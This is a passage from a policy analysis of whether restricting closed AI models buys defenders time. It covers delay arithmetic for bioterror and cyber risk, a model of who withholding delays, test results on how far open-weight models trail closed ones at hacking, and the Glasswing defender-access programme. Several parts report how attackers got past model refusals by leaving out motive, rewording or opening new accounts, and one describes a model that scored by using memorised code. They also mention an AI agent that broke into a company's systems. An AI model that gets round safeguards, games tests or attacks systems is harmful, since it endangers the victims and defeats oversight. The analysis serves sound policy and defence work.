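P = 1 − e^(−0.02 × (10 − d))

Without a delay, P is 18.1%. A six-month delay lowers it to 17.3%, which is a small reduction for a large regulatory effort. But if defenders use the six months to halve the hazard permanently, P falls to about 9.1%.

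That last figure includes everything the defenders achieve, so it overstates the effect of the delay if they would have done the same six months of work anyway, starting on the day attackers got the capability. In that case, the hazard without the delay would have been 2% for half a year and 1% afterwards, and P would have been 10.0%. The delay would then account for less than one percentage point of the improvement. It accounts for the full nine points only if defenders could not have halved the hazard without a head start, for example because the first attack would have overwhelmed them or because nobody would have funded the work later.

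The 2% hazard is invented, but it is not far from what specialists have estimated for one danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

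If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year, the chance of such an epidemic over ten years would be 13.9%. A six-month delay, with the risk at 0.3% a year in the meantime, would lower it only to 13.4%. The experts thought defences could lower the risk far more. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the yearly risk at 1.25%, and estimated that two sets of measures together would reduce it to 0.4%. The first would require frontier models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. This estimate is of little use for judging partial governance, because the first set of measures rules out open-weight frontier models. But governments could require the screening even if open-weight models stay available, and a delay could give them time to set it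 up.

Half a percentage point of annual risk can also mean thousands of expected deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. A rule that postponed all of that added risk by six months would save about 6,000 lives in expectation, even if defenders did nothing with the time.

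A delay might also help against AI systems that act against people without being told to. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models were trustworthy and open ones dangerous, a lead of about six months would let the closed models warn people and help them prepare. But it also says that nobody yet knows how to make closed models trustworthy.

### Defenders need the model too

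Restrictions also block some people who are trying to prevent harm. In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the request contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines.

A fuller calculation has to subtract the harm that blocked defensive uses would have prevented. Suppose the rule also blocks 20 defensive uses a year that would each have prevented 0.1 units of harm, and half of the defenders switch to an open model and prevent 0.05 units each. The loss is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units, so the rule's net benefit in the first row of the table falls from 6.3 to 4.8. The loss would be larger if defenders found it harder to switch than attackers do.

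Timing can matter more than the number of blocked uses. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Both work faster with a better AI model, and the AI company chooses when each side gets one.

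An attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to produce a working exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks on average, which makes the race roughly even. These estimates use the success rates in the paper and leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a published patch. Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders the new model about 24 weeks early cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing it to everyone at once.

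The success rates come from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, so the number of weeks should not be taken literally. A larger problem for calculating total risk is that the attacker in this game has to use the older model until the company releases the new one. In reality, an open-weight model might match Mythos Preview in week 8, and the attacker would then speed up whatever Anthropic had decided.

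### Commey's model of who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of social welfare, defined as benefits minus harms over time, with later years counting for less. The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organized criminals, can look for a substitute if a company withholds its AI model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are a scattered group of software maintainers, companies and public bodies, many with little money.

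A laboratory has already built a model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can choose among four policies:

- controlled access, in which the model stays on the provider's servers or behind some other gate
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone gets the weights later
- safeguarded open weights, published at once with refusals that users can remove
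- minimally restricted open weights, published at once with few safeguards

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ, the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ. A group may have several routes to a substitute, including theft, resold API access, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and another developer's open-weight release. The rates for separate routes add up, so each new open-weight competitor shortens the average wait.

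Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers (λ_S) and 0.70 a year for defenders (λ_D), chosen to show what happens when attackers are somewhat faster.

| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one after a year | 61% | 50% |
| Expected capability that immediate release would add at one year, if the full capability counts as 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
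| Access lost through restriction, in discounted years | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The last row uses the paper's discount rate, ρ = 0.35, under which permanent access from today is worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Access is worth λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) to a group that has to find a substitute. Defenders therefore lose more from restriction than sophisticated attackers do whenever the attackers find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D), which Commey calls access inversion. With these rates, the difference between their losses is 0.18 discounted years, or about two months.

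Attackers may also gain more from the same model. In the baseline, the model is worth 1.10 to a sophisticated attacker and 0.95 to a defender. With these values, immediate release adds more to attackers' expected capability for about the first seven months, and more to defenders' after that. Which side benefits more can therefore depend on whether the assessment covers the next six months or the next year.

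Opportunistic attackers complicate the case for releasing a model. They hardly look for substitutes when a model is restricted, so releasing it gives them almost all of its capability. Withholding the model may therefore stop many casual criminals even if it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

### When does publishing become the better choice?

As sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, withholding the model keeps less from them, while the defenders who go without it lose as much as before. In a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey derives the rate at which publishing overtakes controlled access:

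λ_S* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Publishing would usually be worse than controlled access if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute. θ is the size of that disadvantage, as a fraction of the harm those attackers would do if they had the capability permanently. If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.53 a year, so publishing is better when attackers need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year, so publishing is better only when the average is less than about eight and a half months. At the baseline rate of 0.95, the two policies tie when θ is 0.73.

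There may be no threshold. If publication would cause enough casual misuse, or enough lasting damage because nobody can recall the weights, θ is 1 or more and controlled access is better however fast attackers find substitutes. If publication brings large enough benefits, θ is zero or less and publishing is always better. When defenders are more productive, the threshold is usually lower, because publishing lets more of them contribute.

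In the extreme case where a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another one takes nothing away from that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. The restriction is then worthwhile only if the casual misuse and permanent damage it prevents outweigh the defensive work and other benefits lost.

### Will defenders be ready in time?

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If selected defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is:

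μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The term in brackets lowers that chance to account for the public release. The attackers' rate is 0.95 a year throughout the table, and the first row uses Commey's baseline for defenders, a μ of 2.5.

| Average time defenders need | Six-month window | One-year window | No closing date |
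|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 year | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 2 years | 18% | 26% | 34% |

Fast defenders with a six-month window do better than slow ones with unlimited time. A law that only lengthened the window would soon reach the limit shown in the last column, whereas funding hospitals and water companies to patch their systems would raise every figure in the row. Faster attackers lower that limit for all defenders. In one of the paper's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, and a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

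The probability applies to one representative defender. A window that lets a large software company protect itself in five months may not help the thousands of small organizations that never got early access.

### What the simulations found

In the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises more than proportionally as attackers pull ahead of defenders. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years has the best welfare score, −1.07. Safeguarded open weights score −1.11, controlled access −1.46, and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Commey does not recommend 1.72 years as the window's length, because that figure depends partly on the two-year maximum.

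The simulation then tests 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights are best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values the analyst chose to try, so they are not probabilities and do not show that publishing is usually right. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrower, but in 32.3% when they are wider, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

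The patterns within the simulation are more informative than the totals. Controlled access wins 25.3% of cases in the quarter where sophisticated attackers are slowest to find substitutes, and 12.9% where they are fastest. That difference is smaller than might be expected, given how much of the public argument is about substitutes. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more. Controlled access wins 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It wins 31.5% of cases in the quarter where the benefits of openness are smallest, and 6.5% where they are largest.

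This calculation compares controlled access with publishing the weights, so even a clear result in favor of open weights would not count against safeguards on closed models. A legislature considering rules for OpenAI or Anthropic is usually weighing a different alternative, in which the company keeps the same model on its servers with weaker filters and less monitoring. Weaker filters would give opportunistic attackers more help, but would give defenders far less freedom than a downloaded copy. The substitution formula, with the loss to blocked defenders subtracted, is a better guide to that choice.

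### What the model leaves out

In Commey's model, a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, so an open-weight model that can find software flaws but can't carry out a whole intrusion would have to count as either adequate or no substitute at all. Under the model's other assumptions, attackers and defenders don't compete for scarce hardware or learn from each other, and the selected defenders never leak the AI model. The calculation covers only harms from people who misuse AI, so an accident inside a company's own laboratory would need a separate one.

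The main inputs are also unmeasured. Commey lists six, including how long attackers and defenders take to obtain a usable substitute, how much harm would come from attackers who could not act without a public release, and how often providers' controls block legitimate security work. Benchmark gaps between open and closed models do not provide these numbers, because a model's release date is not the date when a particular group can use it.

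The model's most important omission for partial governance is events that affect attackers and defenders together. It assumes that the attackers' wait and the defenders' wait are independent, but when a developer such as Moonshot publishes an AI model's weights, both groups can download them on the same day.

This would not change the average waits, but it would make large gaps between the two groups less likely. With independent waits at the baseline rates, the chance that attackers have a substitute after one year while defenders have none is about 30%. If public releases account for 0.60 of each group's yearly rate and reach both groups at once, that chance falls to about 15%. Since harm rises steeply with the gap, the model probably overstates how much restriction hurts defenders when open-weight releases are the main substitute.

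However, some groups that can download a model's weights cannot run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models, for its Kimi K3. A state-backed attacker may already have that many, but a small hospital almost certainly does not. Commey tests the effect of this difference by giving attackers and defenders the weights at the same time and varying how long each group needs to put them to use. In the baseline case, immediate publication with safeguards beats giving defenders access first only if defenders can put the weights to use faster than attackers.

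## How far behind are open-weight models, and can defenders use the delay?

Safeguards on a closed model delay attackers only until someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and the first open-weight model reaching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months, depending largely on which tasks the testers used. A few big software companies have fixed many flaws in less time than that, but their customers still have to install the fixes. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than the lag.

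### How to turn test scores into months

Evaluators measure how far behind an open-weight model is by giving it and several earlier closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model with the nearest score, and counting the months between the two release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so it was four months behind on those tasks.

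A lag calculated this way is the age of the closed models that today's open models match. Open models may need more or less time than that to match today's closed models. After an unusually large jump in closed models' capabilities, the measured lag grows only as months pass without an open model catching up.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, combines many tests with a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that model i solves task j with probability:

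p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. CAISI fits these values to the whole grid of results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The closest match for DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

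DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, because the problems had become too easy to separate them. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. A developer can also train a model on material that resembles public tests, which is harder when the developer hasn't seen the tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

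### What the 2026 tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published the most detailed comparison of hacking ability. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported how the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed on 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suited someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally take a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

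AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even when it was released. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has fewer such simulations.

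AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months across both kinds of test, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

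Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month, first as a service and then as downloadable weights. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that it typically matched or trailed the best American models on standard benchmarks but seemed brittle. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much further behind on hacking. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models became able to run any code on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did not manage this on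 any of them.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished six and seven times. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, but AISI's earlier results allow a rough estimate. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was therefore just ahead of Opus 4.6, which was about five months old.

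Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 had shown more mixed results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks presented without a malicious purpose. An attacker could get past such refusals by leaving out the motive, without even altering the weights.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI, in its collection of findings *Open-weight models*, puts it six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models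 by 4 months* that open models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January.

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General ability | 4 months on average |
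| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | General ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | NIST | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Depending on the test, GLM-5.3 can look almost level with the frontier or far behind it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials on the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 longer attacks that required planning and recovering from mistakes, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

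Memorized code can inflate a model's score. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use memorized code, so the lag is not necessarily larger than it looks. But memorization makes tests on well-known software a poor guide to how a model would handle a hospital's private systems.

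The newest results show a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a study, reported by Wired in November, that tested AI models on two simulated break-ins designed by Vals, a model evaluation company. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, achieved about 81% of the goals, and a downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek achieved 21. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

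In a test by the Israeli firm A Security, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in purpose-built web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But the firm tested no Anthropic model, and the OpenAI model whose price it gives, GPT-5.6 Sol, is older than the one Vals used. Every model also ran inside A Security's four-agent hacking system, which may have made up for some of their weaknesses.

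### Why the months are only approximate

All of these lags compare models that testers could access. Companies also have unreleased models, and some partner companies were already using Mythos Preview in March, before it was announced. The security expert Alex Stamos warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese developers may also be holding models back. Ordinary criminals can't use an unreleased model unless it leaks, but it can help defenders who have early access, so their head start may begin before the public release.

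In the government tests, CAISI and AISI switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards, such as request filters, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal who has to work around them gets less help than the scores suggest. For that person, an open-weight model whose scores are five months behind might already be more useful.

Testers may underrate open models, because scores depend on how well the tester sets up the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI did no special tuning, so it thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. Low token limits could also hide ability, but when AISI raised its limit twentyfold and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models as before.

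Cheap models also let attackers make more attempts. If each of Kimi K3's attempts on the simulated network had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time, roughly the success rate of a single attempt by the best closed models. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts before one succeeded. More attempts also would not help a model that always fails at the same step.

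Finally, the underlying scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, 151.6 points on its general index, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months older, to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out the same week. Averages over many models are more reliable, but a one-month difference between two studies' estimates of the lag still means very little.

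### What keeps open-weight models behind?

Computing power partly explains the lag. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. If the Kimi estimate is right, that model was also below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

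But a developer can narrow the gap considerably without training a new model from scratch. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a finished base model particular skills. The two government institutes measured an ExploitBench score of 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3, announced about two months after GLM-5.2, scored 54%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78%. Different testers may have run the benchmark differently, but that is unlikely to explain a score that more than doubled. Restricting chips may therefore slow the next base model more than it slows improvements to the current one.

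Distillation can also shorten the lag. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests this would explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests but much worse at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could have copied Claude's general skills but would have had few examples of its hacking skills to train on.

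If that is correct, filters on closed models turn away criminals and also keep dangerous skills out of the material that open-weight developers learn from, which lengthens the lag for those skills. The test results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement suggests that any protection this gives can wear off within months.

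Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities dropped clearly between 2025 and mid-2026. Edwards and Emberson found that the general lag had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. In CAISI's and NIST's estimates, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were both about four months behind in cyber capabilities, so Z.ai's lag stayed about the same over the summer. For planning, four to seven months is a sensible range for the cyber lag, with no reliable trend in either direction. The Vals results could be the start of another drop, but they come from only two scenarios.

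### Who got Mythos Preview first?

Anthropic tried to let defenders benefit from the lag by withholding Mythos Preview from general release. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find complex flaws and combine them into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites this ability as a main reason for withholding it. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

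On April 7, Anthropic instead announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that would use it to secure their own and open-source software. The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. IBM joined in May, and about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries followed on June 2. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million for groups that work on open-source security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the company's similar programme, Daybreak.

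Mosk's study of Glasswing, published in November, is the best evidence so far on how defenders used the delay. It covers the twelve launch partners and IBM, and compares them mainly with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms had barred from using its models before Glasswing existed. Relative to that group, the Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company per month, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They fixed reported flaws as fast as before. AI discoveries did not overwhelm the staff who check and repair flaws at these companies, contrary to what many people had expected.

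Anthropic chose companies with large security teams, so the result may not carry over to smaller ones. The size of the increase also depends on the comparison group. It was only about 40% relative to 26 large companies outside China, according to a summary of the study reproduced in Mediafax's article.

Outside researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, did not get the model. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. The restricted release therefore also helped some companies that were not part of it.

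The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change after the launch. Before it, attackers exploited 1.4% of the companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk estimates that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. The share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. At the summary's starting point of 29 disclosures a month, 1.4% is about 0.4 exploited flaws per company. After the launch, 0.5% of 65 disclosures is about 0.3, and the difference is too small to count as a reduction in attacks.

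The results show that the extra disclosures did not give attackers a wave of new targets, which was a real worry. Any reduction in attacks might come later, because a criminal using GLM-5.3 in October cannot find a flaw that Microsoft fixed in May. But nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

The head start lasted about five months by the strictest measure. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and in Anthropic's own trials it exploited the Chrome flaws almost as well as Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 matched only closed models from early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview, so the head start had not yet ended for longer and more varied attacks.

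Some critics think such restrictions are already pointless. A Lawfare commentary agrees that freely available models have become extremely useful for organizing cyberattacks. The critics are right about tasks that open-weight models can already do, but those companies found and fixed a great many flaws while no open-weight model could do what Mythos Preview did.

Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and vetted security partners evaluated the model in that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is long enough to warn the projects' maintainers, but probably too short for many of them to write and test a fix.

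### How quickly do fixes reach users?

A patch protects nobody until customers install it. Mosk's data record when companies fixed their flaws but not when users updated, so the study cannot measure how much safer computers became. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Each flaw still had to be checked and repaired, and its patch released and installed.

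Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix can be visible in the source code before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. In another test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. According to Kumari, the model combined them into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

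Customers usually install a fix over the weeks after a company publishes it, but these tests suggest that an attacker with a downloaded model may now need less than a day to exploit the flaw. Browsers update themselves and can be safe soon after a patch ships. A hospital often has to check with a scanner's manufacturer before changing the software, and some old equipment never gets another update. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

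Delangue's point holds wherever updates are automatic, because once a software company has a good fix, copying it to a million machines costs almost nothing. Papadatos's point holds for defenders who need a person to approve, test or pay for each change.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, each new closed model gives defenders another chance to find flaws before attackers can. Defenders have to use every chance, because a stronger model will find flaws that the previous one missed.

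### Is the buffer long enough for biology?

In 2025 Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. She argues that the first company to reach a capability spends heavily on it, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. To stop the spread permanently, governments would have to control ever smaller and more common computers. Toner thinks they should instead expect the capability to spread and use the buffer to make society more resilient.

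The argument gives governments a reason to regulate closed models even though open ones will catch up. If OpenAI or Anthropic released a dangerous capability without safeguards, attackers would have it on the first day, and defenders would have no buffer, however far behind open models were. To use the buffer, defenders need to know which capability is coming and have the money and authority to act.

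A delay of four to seven months is long enough to be useful for patching software. Mosk cites research showing that when attackers exploit a previously unknown flaw, a patch comes out a median of 9 days after the attack is detected, and 34 days on average. Installing it can take weeks or months more. Many organizations could still complete several rounds of patching before an open-weight model caught up.

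Medical countermeasures take much longer. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and Britain authorized the first fully trialled vaccine nearly eleven months later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Vaccinating half of the world's population against Covid-19 took about another year after the first authorization. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but manufacturers would still have to produce billions of doses.

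If preparation times vary randomly in the way Commey's model assumes, a guaranteed five-month head start is enough for 99% of defenders who need one month on average to prepare, but only 13% of those who need three years on average.

Software defenders can also run the same AI model as the attacker, find the same flaw and fix it before an attack. Biological defenders cannot vaccinate a population against a pathogen that does not exist yet, so their preparation has to be more general, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and watching for unusual outbreaks. Some of these measures could be introduced quickly. A government that has already drafted a screening law might bring it into force within a five-month buffer, but one starting from nothing almost certainly would not.

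The buffer could also be shorter in biology than in software. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other fields, and none of the lags in the table above measures the ability to help someone make a pathogen. The nearest evidence is CAISI's general science tests, where open models score close to the frontier. On one set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 79% and Mythos Preview 83%. Answering Olympiad-style questions is very different from fixing a failed experiment, so the real lag in laboratory skills might be longer. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

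Governments therefore need to start preparing before a frontier model shows a dangerous biological ability, because the work takes years and they would have only months left once it does.

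## Do people refused by closed models turn to open ones?

Some do, but many of the attackers whom investigators described in 2026 kept using closed models after a refusal. They reworded the request, opened new accounts or tried a rival company's model. Several criminal groups also stole other people's access.

We cannot tell from any of these cases what share of blocked users switch to an open-weight model (s in the substitution formula). Anthropic knows whom it has banned but not what they used next. A security firm that finds a DeepSeek model among an attacker's tools can rarely determine whether another company had already blocked that attacker.

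### What providers see before and after a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases range from fraud and hacking to weapons development. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not typical. In a separate analysis of hacking, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of attackers may differ, because one person can open many accounts and the count leaves out everyone the company missed.

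A closed provider can follow a project for weeks. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group had spread the work over many sessions to hide its purpose, and Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. When a test rocket apparently failed, the group came back within hours to work out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, passed information to outside partners and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so the ban couldn't stop the group from using it.

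The same report includes five cases of research that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not say that they meant harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity. Some or all of these efforts may have been legitimate science.

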